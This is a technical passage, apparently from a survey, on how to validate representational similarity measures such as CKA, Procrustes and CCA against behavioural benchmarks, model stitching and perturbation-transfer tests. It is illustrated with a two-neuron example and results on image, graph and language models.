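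Ablating neurons may give later layers activations unlike any they received in training, so the network's errors can reflect these unfamiliar inputs as well as the loss of information. Deleting directions before training a probe avoids this problem because the probe is trained on what is left.

Bo and colleagues asked which measures reproduce the behavioural differences among 19 varied image models, some of them untrained. For each of 17 datasets, they built a table for each measure showing the similarity between every two models, and another table averaging nine or ten comparisons of the models' outputs (the paper gives both figures). They then correlated each measure's table with the output table.

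| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | 0.52 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.26 |
| Mean CCA | 0.19 |

RSA, like CKA, compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs, but it uses only the rank order of the entries. Linear predictivity fits a regression from one network's neurons to each neuron of the other and measures how accurate the predictions are on new inputs. Neuroscientists often use it to compare artificial networks with brains, so its low score matters beyond machine learning.

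Bo and colleagues attribute the low score to the flexibility of the regression, which can map a complex arrangement of inputs onto a simpler one and still predict well. For example, trained networks predicted the activations of untrained networks well, so these pairs received high similarity scores even though the networks behaved very differently.

The behavioural comparisons also agreed with one another more (mean correlation 0.85) than the similarity measures did (0.75). This makes the average of the behavioural comparisons a fairly stable ground truth, at least for object classification. The ranking of the similarity measures may still depend heavily on the easy contrast between trained and untrained networks, which Procrustes and CKA separated particularly well.

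### *ReSi*: networks that differ only in seed

The two prediction tests in *ReSi* lack such an easy contrast because the ten models in each set differ only in seed. The next table shows the results on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, for seven architectures from three families. ResNets and VGGs are convolutional networks, and ViTs are transformers for images. Each cell gives the correlation with accuracy difference, then the correlation with JSD.

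| Architecture | Procrustes | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.30 | −0.11 / 0.36 |
| ResNet34 | −0.16 / 0.22 | −0.07 / 0.08 | −0.13 / 0.26 |
| ResNet101 | 0.15 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.30 | −0.04 / 0.32 |
| VGG11 | −0.02 / −0.02 | 0.03 / −0.13 | −0.22 / 0.05 |
| VGG19 | 0.03 / 0.19 | −0.20 / −0.06 | 0.07 / 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.07 / −0.26 | −0.26 / 0.04 | −0.01 / 0.47 |
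| ViT-L/32 | 0.06 / −0.15 | 0.05 / −0.07 | 0.25 / −0.30 |

None of these measures correlates positively with JSD on all seven architectures. Jaccard similarity comes closest and has the highest average correlation, about 0.21, compared with 0.08 for Procrustes and 0.07 for CKA. But its correlation is 0.47 on ViT-B/32 and −0.30 on ViT-L/32, a larger version of the same design, where pairs with higher Jaccard similarity tended to have outputs that were further apart.

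The sign of the correlation can also depend on how the test compares outputs. On the ten VGG19 models, Procrustes correlates at 0.19 with JSD but at −0.33 with disagreement, although the models and similarity scores are the same in both cases.

Graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph (for instance, papers linked by citations), give similarly unstable results. The correlation between Procrustes and accuracy difference ranges from 0.39 for the GCN architecture on the Flickr graph to −0.29 for the GraphSAGE architecture on the Cora citation graph. Changing only the dataset can reverse the sign. Second-order cosine similarity, which compares how inputs relate to their neighbours, has a correlation of 0.54 for GCN on Flickr and −0.47 for GCN on OGBN-Arxiv, a larger citation graph.

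Preprocessing also affects the results. Klabunde and colleagues tested Procrustes with and without first dividing each representation by its Frobenius norm. For GraphSAGE on Flickr, the correlation with JSD was 0.63 with normalisation and −0.18 without it, evidently because differences in the overall size of the activations hid the relationship. Normalising does not always help. For ResNet101 on ImageNet100, the correlation was slightly higher without it, at 0.39 against 0.34.

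### Why accuracy difference is the weaker signal

On ImageNet100, accuracy difference provides little signal for the measures to reproduce. The 24 measures and seven architectures yield 164 correlations, as one measure lacks results for four architectures. If we treat the pairs of models as independent, which makes significance easier to reach, most measures need a correlation of about 0.29 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level.

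| Ground truth | Significant correlations out of 164 | Of these, negative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 12 | 4 |
| Disagreement | 27 | 9 |
| JSD | 35 | 10 |

Chance alone would produce about eight, which is close to the count for accuracy difference but well below the counts for disagreement and JSD. Many of the 24 measures resemble each other, so the counts are only a rough guide. GraphSAGE on Flickr shows the same contrast, with six measures reaching significance against accuracy difference and 14 against JSD. CKA scores 0.27 against accuracy difference and 0.58 against JSD, and Procrustes scores 0.28 and 0.63.

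A simple calculation shows why accuracy difference is so noisy. Let $b$ be the number of test items that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. Then

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}=\frac{|b-c|}{N},\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{dis}}\ge\frac{b+c}{N}.$$

Suppose two models are tested on 5,000 images, with $b=400$ classified correctly only by the first model and $c=380$ only by the second. Their accuracies differ by 20 images, or 0.4 points, but they disagree on at least 780 images, or 15.6%. With a new test set of the same size, $b-c$ would typically shift by about $\sqrt{780}\approx 28$ images, which is more than the difference. The sum $b+c$ would shift by about 26 images, only 3% of its value. Disagreement therefore has far less relative noise than the accuracy difference, but ranking pairs of models by disagreement is not very informative unless it varies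 between pairs by more than this noise.

The 45 accuracy differences also come from only ten accuracies. If chance raises one model's measured accuracy by half a point, the differences for all nine of its pairs change. Disagreement and JSD compare two models' predictions on each item, so they contain information that the ten accuracies don't.

Finally, accuracy is a single number, so among any three models the largest difference in accuracy must equal the sum of the other two. For models that score 88.0%, 88.2% and 88.5%, the differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points. Distances between representations don't have to add up this way, and three networks can all be equally far from one another. A measure that correctly assigns them equal distances cannot reproduce the order of their accuracy differences.

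Unlike accuracy, JSD can also detect a change in the activations that does not affect which items the model answers correctly.

### Comparing whole networks (2026)

All these tests compare one layer at a time. Khandait and Gerken combine several layers of each network before comparing the networks. For each layer $\ell$, they compute a table of similarities between all $N$ inputs and centre it so that its rows and columns sum to zero. They then turn this centred table $K_\ell$ into a matrix of probabilities:

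$$P_\ell=\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha_\ell K_\ell$$

Here $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is a table of ones, and $\alpha_\ell$ is small enough to keep every entry from becoming negative. Each row sums to 1, so we can read entry $(i,j)$ as the probability of stepping from input $i$ to input $j$ in a random walk. Inputs that are more alike have a higher probability of a step between them. Multiplying the matrices of two layers gives a walk that takes one step in each:

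$$P_2P_1=\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha_2\alpha_1K_2K_1$$

The cross terms vanish because the rows and columns of $K_1$ and $K_2$ sum to zero. Centring in CKA removes the constant first term, and CKA is unaffected by the factor $\alpha_2\alpha_1$, so the comparison depends only on the product $K_2K_1$. Khandait and Gerken call this technique alternating diffusion and apply it to CKA and to distance correlation, a related measure computed from distances between inputs.

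They also try a simpler variant that takes two steps within a single layer, replacing $K$ with $K^2$. For linear CKA, this compares eighth powers of the singular values instead of fourth powers, which gives the largest directions even more weight. The final score is one third this two-step score and two thirds the ordinary one, so it stays close to ordinary CKA. Against accuracy difference, the variant scores 0.38 on ResNet18 and 0.18 on ResNet101, compared with 0.36 and 0.16 for ordinary CKA. Both are the highest scores among the compared measures, but gains of 0.02 from 45 overlapping pairs are too small to establish an improvement.

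Combining layers has larger effects. The next table compares ordinary distance correlation at the last hidden layer with the version that combines several layers. SmolLM2 is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its two datasets are a set of film reviews and MNLI, which contains pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model has to classify.

| Models and data | Ground truth | One layer | Several layers |
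|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, film reviews | Accuracy difference | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| SmolLM2, film reviews | JSD | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | Accuracy difference | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | JSD | 0.13 | −0.34 |
| VGG11, ImageNet100 | Accuracy difference | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| VGG19, ImageNet100 | Accuracy difference | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet100 | Accuracy difference | 0.31 | 0.17 |
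| ViT-L/32, ImageNet100 | Accuracy difference | 0.03 | −0.19 |

The 0.74 is the highest score of any measure on that test, and the multi-layer version of CKA also does well, with 0.66. The measure that scored 0.74 also leads on accuracy difference for film reviews, on both SmolLM2 and BERT. But the improvement does not carry over to MNLI, although Khandait and Gerken used the same architecture and combined the same layers. They describe their results on graph networks as mixed.

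The choice of layers also complicates the comparison. Khandait and Gerken chose different layers for each architecture and test, whereas the older measures always used the last hidden layer. For SmolLM2, they combined three layers for the accuracy test and four for the JSD test. They report that layers spread across the network work best for accuracy and the deepest layers work best for JSD. If they chose these layers by looking at benchmark scores, part of the gain comes from fitting the method to the test. The drop on MNLI is consistent with this explanation, though the two tasks may just depend on different layers.

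Khandait and Gerken avoided this choice by combining all eight layers of the smaller BERT models when they reran Ding and colleagues' challenge tests. The multi-layer version of CKA reached a Spearman correlation of 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numerical reasoning, compared with 0.24 and 0.12 for the best earlier averages. (Khandait and Gerken's table appears to swap the headings for Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, judging by the values it repeats from Ding and colleagues.)

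Those earlier figures are averages over separate layers, some of which did much better than others. On antonyms, the best single layer reached 0.35 with PWCCA, still below the score from combining layers. On numerical reasoning, ordinary CKA scored 0.26 at layer 6, higher than the 0.20 from all eight layers together. Choosing the best of eight layers after seeing the scores inflates the single-layer result, but the comparison shows that combining layers can also weaken a signal that is strongest in one of them.

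## What agreement with predictions can and cannot show

Two networks can share a representation and still make different predictions, because their later layers differ. They can also make identical predictions from different representations, if the later layers ignore or undo the difference. Grounding by prediction assumes that networks with different outputs have different representations, which is false in the first case. The rank correlations in the last section lower a measure's score for separating two networks whose outputs agree, so they also assume that networks with different representations have different outputs, which is false in the second case.

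### A two-neuron example

Suppose a network receives two uncorrelated inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and has to output $x_1$. Three networks solve this task perfectly by copying their first hidden neuron to the output:

- The **plain** network has hidden neurons $(x_1, x_2)$.
- The **stretched** network has hidden neurons $(x_1, 10x_2)$.
- The **trimmed** network has hidden neurons $(x_1, 0)$.

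For the plain and stretched networks, the formula for linear CKA gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1^2+10^2}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+100^2}}\approx 0.71.$$

The table compares all three pairs. Mean CCA again divides by the full width of the layer, here two.

| Pair | Difference in outputs | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance (maximum 2) | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain–stretched | none | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1 |
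| Plain–trimmed | none | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1/2 |
| Stretched–trimmed | none | 0.01 | 1.80 | 1/2 |

The stretched and trimmed networks give the same output for every input, yet their CKA is close to zero. Most of the variance in the stretched layer lies along $x_2$, which neither network uses for its output and which is absent from the trimmed layer.

In the reverse case, two copies of the plain network have identical hidden layers, but one copy outputs $x_1$ and the other outputs $x_2$. Every similarity measure therefore gives its highest score, although the outputs are uncorrelated. Two classifiers with identical hidden layers can even disagree on every input, if one predicts the class from the sign of $x_1$ and the other from the sign of $-x_1$.

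### Which networks share a function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a hidden layer has when the function is fixed. They studied two-layer linear networks, which compute $\hat y = W_2W_1x$ and have the hidden representation $h=W_1x$. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, the weights minimise the mean squared training error exactly when

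$$W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}=\Sigma_{yx},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\Sigma_{yx}$ that of the targets with the inputs. This condition constrains only the product $W_2W_1$, so the output weights can undo any invertible map of the hidden layer, as in Raghu and colleagues' argument for CCA.

Networks with the same training error can have hidden layers that differ by more than an invertible map. The training inputs vary along some directions that don't help predict the target, like $x_2$ in the example. The hidden layer can contain these directions in almost any amount, as long as the output weights can cancel them. The training inputs don't vary at all along other directions, so the training error doesn't determine how the network treats them.

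Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of optimal network by what else the weights minimise. In the table, $X$ is the matrix of training inputs.

| Type of solution | Also minimises | Where all networks of this type agree | Representation of the training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | training inputs | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | all inputs | almost arbitrary |
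| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | training inputs | fixed up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | all inputs | fixed up to rotation and reflection |

The types overlap. All three networks in the example are least-squares solutions, and the trimmed one is also a minimum weight-norm solution. Its squared weights add up to 2, compared with 3 for the plain network and 102 for the stretched one.

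To show how arbitrary a representation can be, Braun and colleagues chose optimal weights for a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, such that the items' hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant. They also used a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

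For the two network types with a fixed representation, the table of dot products between the inputs' representations depends only on the training data. Two networks of the same type and width, trained on the same data, therefore have a CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0. Two networks of different types may not have these values, even if they compute the same function.

Braun and colleagues also simulated random walks through the optimal weights and compared the representations along the way. For least-squares solutions, the RSA score fluctuated unpredictably whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Linear predictivity depended mainly on the type of solution. Networks that kept the irrelevant input directions predicted other networks well, even ones that computed a different function, because their hidden layers contained more to predict from. Networks that had dropped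 those directions were poor predictors of networks that kept them, even when both computed the same function.

### Why noise in the weights constrains the representation

Networks trained in practice don't arrange their inputs in the shape of an elephant, so something must favour some solutions over others. Braun and colleagues examined three possible causes.

Robustness to noisy inputs does not constrain the hidden layer much. If we add noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to each input, the output shifts by $W_2W_1\xi$, and the expected squared error grows by $\sigma^2\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$. This increase depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is $(1, 0)$ for all three example networks, so each has an extra error of $\sigma^2$. Robustness to input noise therefore selects the least-squares solutions, whose representations can still be almost arbitrary.

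Generalisation doesn't constrain the hidden representation either, because the error on new data also depends only on $W_2W_1$. Among networks with minimal training error, doing well on a second dataset restricts only how they map input directions that didn't vary in the first. Good test accuracy is therefore no evidence that a hidden layer reflects the structure of the task.

Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each layer separately. If $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$ are random changes to the two weight matrices, the output becomes

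$$(W_2+\Xi_2)(W_1+\Xi_1)x = W_2W_1x+\Xi_2h+W_2\Xi_1x+\Xi_2\Xi_1x.$$

The term $\Xi_2h$ grows with the size of the hidden activations, and $W_2\Xi_1x$ grows with the output weights. With suitably scaled noise and $P$ training inputs, Braun and colleagues show that the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right),$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on the weights. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this loss, and their representation is fixed up to rotation and reflection.

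Suppose every weight in the example receives independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error is then $3\sigma^2$ for the trimmed network, $4\sigma^2$ for the plain one and $103\sigma^2$ for the stretched one, leaving out a small term that is the same for all three. At $\sigma=0.1$, the stretched network's error is about as large as the variance of its output.

Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks trained on MNIST. They altered each network without changing its function, by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons that had no effect on the output. Weight noise then raised the test error faster than in the original networks, but input noise did not. Duplication had a smaller effect because the copies averaged out some of the weight noise.

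Training methods that keep weights small, such as penalising large weights, also favour these robust solutions. They can therefore lead networks with the same function to have similar representations, although the function alone doesn't require it. A high rank correlation in a prediction test may therefore not hold for networks trained in another way. However, the proofs cover only two-layer linear networks and don't show which solution a given training method reaches.

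### When similar representations are sufficient

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* seems to contradict these findings, because Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, although the converse does not hold. The apparent conflict comes from their definitions.

Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two representations of an input $X$, and let $Y$ be the label to predict. Almudévar and Ortega call the representations functionally similar for this task when two conditions hold:

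$$I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=0.$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$ measures how much the representation $Z_2$ adds to our knowledge of the label $Y$ once we know $Z_1$. If both this term and $I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)$ are zero, the two representations contain the same information about the label. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input $X$ in place of $Y$.

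If the label is a function of the input, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the label. The converse fails because networks can discard different details that the task doesn't need. For example, the plain and trimmed networks both contain everything needed to output $x_1$, but only the plain one contains $x_2$.

Almudévar and Ortega define functional similarity by the best predictions that anyone could make from a representation, whereas Braun and colleagues compare the outputs that the networks actually produce. If one copy of the plain network outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$, they have different functions in Braun and colleagues' sense. They are still functionally similar for both tasks under Almudévar and Ortega's definition, because either output could be predicted from either hidden layer. The two results are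 therefore compatible.

Prediction tests such as those in *ReSi* use the networks' actual outputs, so the guarantee applies to them only if each network's final classifier makes nearly the best possible use of its last hidden layer. This is plausible on ordinary test data when all the networks learned the same labels well, but less so on shifted data, which the classifiers were not trained for.

Shifted data creates a further problem when the representations come from ordinary data, as in Ding and colleagues' tests. Suppose a third input, $x_3$, is always 0 in ordinary data. If one network has a hidden neuron that computes $x_1$ and another has one that computes $x_1+5x_3$, the two neurons have identical activations on that data, and no similarity measure can distinguish them. The networks behave differently when $x_3$ varies.

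The guarantee also requires exact equality. A score can stay just below the maximum despite a serious loss, as in the earlier example where CKA was still 0.9999 after two directions had been deleted. For imperfect similarity, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, to bound the error from stitching, which means connecting part of one network to part of another.

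To measure imperfect similarity, Almudévar and Ortega fit a map from one representation to the other and calculate the share of variance it explains, $R^2$. They do this in both directions and keep the lower value. The score depends on which maps are allowed. For the plain and stretched networks, it is 1 if any linear map is allowed, but 0.60 if the map can only rotate, reflect and scale all directions equally. In their experiments on fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the score from the more restricted maps.

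They then compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, always within one broad type of architecture. As the $R^2$ score approached 1, the probability that two layers were functionally similar also approached 1. Many pairs with low scores were functionally similar too. The experiments did not include transformers or language models.

A high score under a suitable measure is better evidence of functional similarity than a low score is of functional difference. Rank correlation, however, weights misleadingly high and misleadingly low scores equally.

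### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

The two-neuron example also shows how to obtain almost any CKA score without changing the outputs. Compare the trimmed network with one whose hidden neurons are $(x_1, s\,x_2)$, where $s$ is any number we like. Their CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^4}}.$$

For a CKA of 0.5 we set $s\approx1.32$, and for a CKA of 0.1 we set $s\approx3.15$.

In comparable work on trained networks, Davari and colleagues modified several layers so that the CKA scores between them matched values chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour hardly changed (as reported in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues). A prediction test on ordinary trained networks may miss this weakness because it covers only the variation among those networks.

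One reply is that a measure may be right to respond to differences that the outputs don't show. The direction $x_2$ has no effect on the outputs of the example networks, but it matters in other ways:

- **Robustness.** Weight noise harms the stretched network far more than the trimmed one.
- **Reuse.** A new classifier could read $x_2$ from the plain or the stretched network, but not from the trimmed one.
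- **Further training.** If a new task depends on $x_2$, gradient descent will learn it faster from the stretched layer than from the plain one, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues gave.

Someone who wants to know whether two networks will give the same answers can treat a low CKA between the stretched and trimmed networks as a false alarm, but someone choosing a network to adapt to a new task cannot. To pass a test based on designed groups, a measure may even have to distinguish networks that behave identically.

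Someone could use this reply to excuse any unwanted score, so it needs evidence in each case. Anyone who claims that a measure has found a meaningful hidden difference should be able to name a consequence of that difference and test for it, for instance by adding noise to the weights or training a probe for a different task.

### Stitching one network into another

Another way to test a hidden layer is to intervene on it. In model stitching, the experimenter joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of another and checks whether the combination still works. Let $f$ be the source network up to its chosen layer, and let $g$ be the part of the receiving network after its own chosen layer. A simple map $T$, usually linear plus a constant, connects $f$ to $g$, so the stitched network computes $g(T(f(x)))$. The experimenter fits $T$ and leaves both networks unchanged. The similarity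 score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by that of the receiving network.

Researchers disagree about how to fit the map. Task loss matching trains it to predict the correct labels $y$ as well as possible:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(g_2(T(f(x))),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. Direct matching ignores the labels and tries to reproduce the activations that the receiving network would have had:

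$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(f(x))-g_1(x)\rVert.$$

In 2021, two groups used stitching to show that networks trained on the same task under different settings could be joined with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that successful networks learn similar representations. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that task loss matching makes such evidence unreliable.

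The experiment used ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti), all trained on CIFAR-10. Within a network, each layer should be most similar to itself. Between networks, each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth, which is the test Kornblith and colleagues proposed. The table shows how often each method made the expected match. The last row follows from the number of layers, 8 in the ResNet and 12 in the transformer.

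| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, ViT | Same depth in another network, ResNet | Same depth in another network, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

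Task loss matching often failed to match a layer to itself, even though copying the activations would have reproduced the original network exactly. Near-ties may explain some of these failures, because many distant layers could be stitched with almost no loss of accuracy and small fluctuations could then decide which layer ranked first. Even so, a score that barely distinguishes distant layers is of little use for comparing them.

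Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the trained maps produced activations unlike any the receiving network normally has, but that these still led it to the right label. To check, they trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from those caused by unrelated images. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the activations produced by task loss matching from normal ones, even though the stitched networks were mostly very accurate. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations looked normal.

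Their criticism makes a successful task-loss stitch weaker evidence that the representations are similar. A failed stitch is more informative, because if even a map trained on the labels cannot make the receiving network work, the source layer probably lacks the necessary information in a form that such a map can use.

Almudévar and Ortega show that task loss matching estimates how much usable information about the label the receiving layer has beyond what the source layer provides. By this measure, two layers that both separate the ten classes can be equivalent even if they arrange the images quite differently. They also show that stitching in one direction is not enough. A layer can always be stitched into the next one, because the network already contains a suitable map, but information lost between the layers may make the reverse impossible. They therefore take the lower of the scores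 for the two directions.

Direct matching can make networks that rely on different cues appear similar. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on copies in which the colour of a single added pixel indicated the class. The second network performed only slightly better than chance on ordinary images, yet its deep layers could be stitched into the first network with high apparent similarity, whether the map was trained to match labels, outputs or activations.

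Their remedy tests whether the two networks ignore the same things. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until the source network represents the result, $x'$, almost exactly as it represents $x$. They then fit the map so that the stitched network responds to $x'$ as the receiving network does. If the receiving network distinguishes $x'$ from $x$, this map gives the wrong response to ordinary images. When they used this procedure, the apparent similarity of the pixel-trained network quickly fell to chance.

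Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that standard stitching maps could learn to use added pixels that neither network had seen in training, so some of the stitched network's success can come from the map itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests one control, which is to stitch from a randomly initialised network and see how well the map does without learned features.

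None of these experiments establishes one correct way to stitch. Athanasiadis and colleagues judge the methods by whether they separate networks that use different cues, and acknowledge that there is no "oracle" for functional similarity. A researcher who only wants to know whether a layer contains enough information to classify the images may prefer a method that ignores which cues that information came from.

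### Transferring a perturbation

Stitching replaces a layer's activations entirely. A more local test changes them slightly in one network and checks whether the corresponding change has the same effect in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies this test to pairs of Pythia models, small language models of different sizes that share a vocabulary. The procedure has four steps:

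1. Fit a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, using half of the texts.
2. In a new text, perturb the first model's activations at one position and record how its predictions of the next token change.
3. Send the same perturbation through the map, add the result to the second model's activations at that position, and record the change in its predictions.
4. Correlate the two changes over many perturbations.

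The test also needs false maps that should fail, such as the fitted map followed by a random rotation. The table gives medians over four pairs of models. The $R^2$ column shows how well each map predicts the second model's activations on new text. A negative value means the map does worse than a constant guess.

| Map | $R^2$ | Linear CKA | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
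| Fitted map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Fitted after shuffling the pairs of activations | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Fitted to an untrained second model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The rotation leaves CKA unchanged because CKA compares the two sets of activations and doesn't use the map. CKA is working as intended, but a high CKA can't support a claim that a particular direction in one network corresponds to a particular direction in another. A good $R^2$ isn't sufficient either, because the map fitted on disjoint text predicts the activations fairly well but doesn't transfer the effects.

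In the two-neuron example, the correct map from the plain to the stretched network leaves $x_1$ alone and multiplies $x_2$ by 10. Adding 1 to the first hidden neuron raises the plain network's output by 1, and the mapped change also raises the stretched network's output by 1. If we rotate the map by 90 degrees, the change goes to the second neuron and has no effect on the output. The test detects this rotation, whereas CKA is 0.71 with either map.

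The same test gave similar results on ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. The correlation of effects was close to 1 for the genuine maps and close to 0 for the false ones.

The scores depend on how the activations are perturbed. An earlier version of the experiment overwrote the activations at every position with an average taken from another text. This pushed both models towards the same common words, and a control using random tokens scored 0.70, while a genuine pair scored 0.39. Changing only one position largely removed this shared response. The test also requires both models to have the same set of possible outputs. The largest Pythia model in the experiment has only 410 million parameters.

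### Interventions as a ground truth

A rank correlation between similarity scores and output differences across a set of networks can show that less similar pairs tend to behave more differently, but not whether the networks in a particular pair use the features that make them similar. An intervention can test this for a single pair. If a perturbation mapped from one network to the other has the expected effect, and perturbations mapped with rotated or shuffled maps do not, the correspondence includes directions that affect both networks' predictions. Interventions also work on networks with identical outputs, where there are no output differences to rank.

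Stitching removes one of the difficulties described at the start of this section. The two copies of the plain network have identical hidden layers, but one outputs $x_1$ and the other $x_2$, so comparing their outputs suggests that their representations differ. If we stitch the hidden layer of one copy into the other, the stitched network gives exactly the receiving network's output. Both outputs come from the receiving network's final layer, so the difference between the two copies' final layers no longer affects the comparison.

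These tests evaluate a pair of layers and a map between them. To validate a similarity measure, one would have to run them on many pairs and check whether the measure ranks the pairs in the same order as the tests do. The tests' ranking would depend on which maps are permitted, how they are fitted and which perturbations are chosen. Testing many pairs would also take a lot of compute. Balogh and Jelasity computed about 40,000 stitching maps for their study, and their experiments, including preliminary ones, took more than one and a half years of GPU time.

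## What tests against designed groups have found

No similarity measure has separated every kind of designed group. CKA matches layers almost perfectly across small convolutional networks but much less reliably across small vision transformers. PWCCA scores follow layer order perfectly in some graph networks but barely follow it in an image network. Some of these failures show what a measure ignores, while others probably arise because the groups did not differ as the experimenters supposed.

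### Matching layers across seeds

CKA became popular in large part because of the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. They applied the test to ten copies of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and to ten transformers that translate English into German. The table shows how often each measure matched a layer to the one at the same depth in another copy. The ranges for the transformers cover four places to record activations within a layer.

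| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99% | 74–96% |
| Linear regression | 45% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22% | – |
| PWCCA | 11% | 87–96% |
| SVCCA | 10% | 76–90% |
| Mean CCA | 1% | 85–95% |
| Random choice | 11% | 8% |

SVCCA removes each layer's lowest-variance directions before averaging the CCA correlations. Kornblith and colleagues tried several cut-offs for this removal, but none revealed the order of the convolutional layers.

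Mean CCA did far worse than random choice on the convolutional networks, so it must have been biased towards the wrong layers, probably because the layers differ in width. The average squared CCA correlation between two unrelated layers is about $D/N$, where $D$ is the number of neurons in the wider layer and $N$ the number of inputs. If each position in the image counts as a separate neuron, the first layers have $32\cdot32\cdot16=16{,}384$ neurons, and some later ones have $8\cdot8\cdot64=4{,}096$. With the 50,000 training images as inputs, a later layer would score about 0.33 against an unrelated first layer, but only 0.08 against an unrelated layer of its own size. CCA can match the later layer to its true counterpart only if their similarity raises their score by more than this difference.

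The transformer results fit this explanation. All layers of these networks have the same width, so no layer gains an advantage from its width, and the CCA measures do about as well as CKA. CCA's failure on convolutional networks is therefore not evidence that it fails everywhere.

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to compare networks of different architectures, where other measures found no meaningful pattern. They found that when a network is made deeper, the new layers seem to fit in between the old ones. In one very deep network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers closely resembled the last layer. Linear classifiers trained on each layer supported this finding, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. These results made CKA attractive for exploring networks, beyond its score on the matching test.

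Layer matching is still a narrow test. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiment with small vision transformers, described earlier, linear CKA matched layers at the same depth only 35% of the time. A measure can also score well without comparing how the networks arrange their inputs. If the average size of the activations rose steadily with depth in every network, a measure that compared only this average could match every layer.

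### Four tests on a graph network and an image network

The four tests in *ReSi* that use designed groups cover more kinds of difference. Three compare groups of networks whose training data contained different amounts of random labels, shortcuts (added cues that give away the class) or augmentation (distortions such as noise). Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well the similarity scores pick out the pairs that belong to the same group. It is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks as more similar than every pair from different groups, and about 0.29 for random similarity scores with three groups of five networks. The fourth test checks whether layers of one network become less alike as the distance between them grows, and its score is a rank correlation.

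In each cell of the table, the first number is for GraphSAGE on the Flickr graph and the second for ResNet18 on ImageNet100.

| Measure | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.66 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.42 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Procrustes | 0.43 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.55 |
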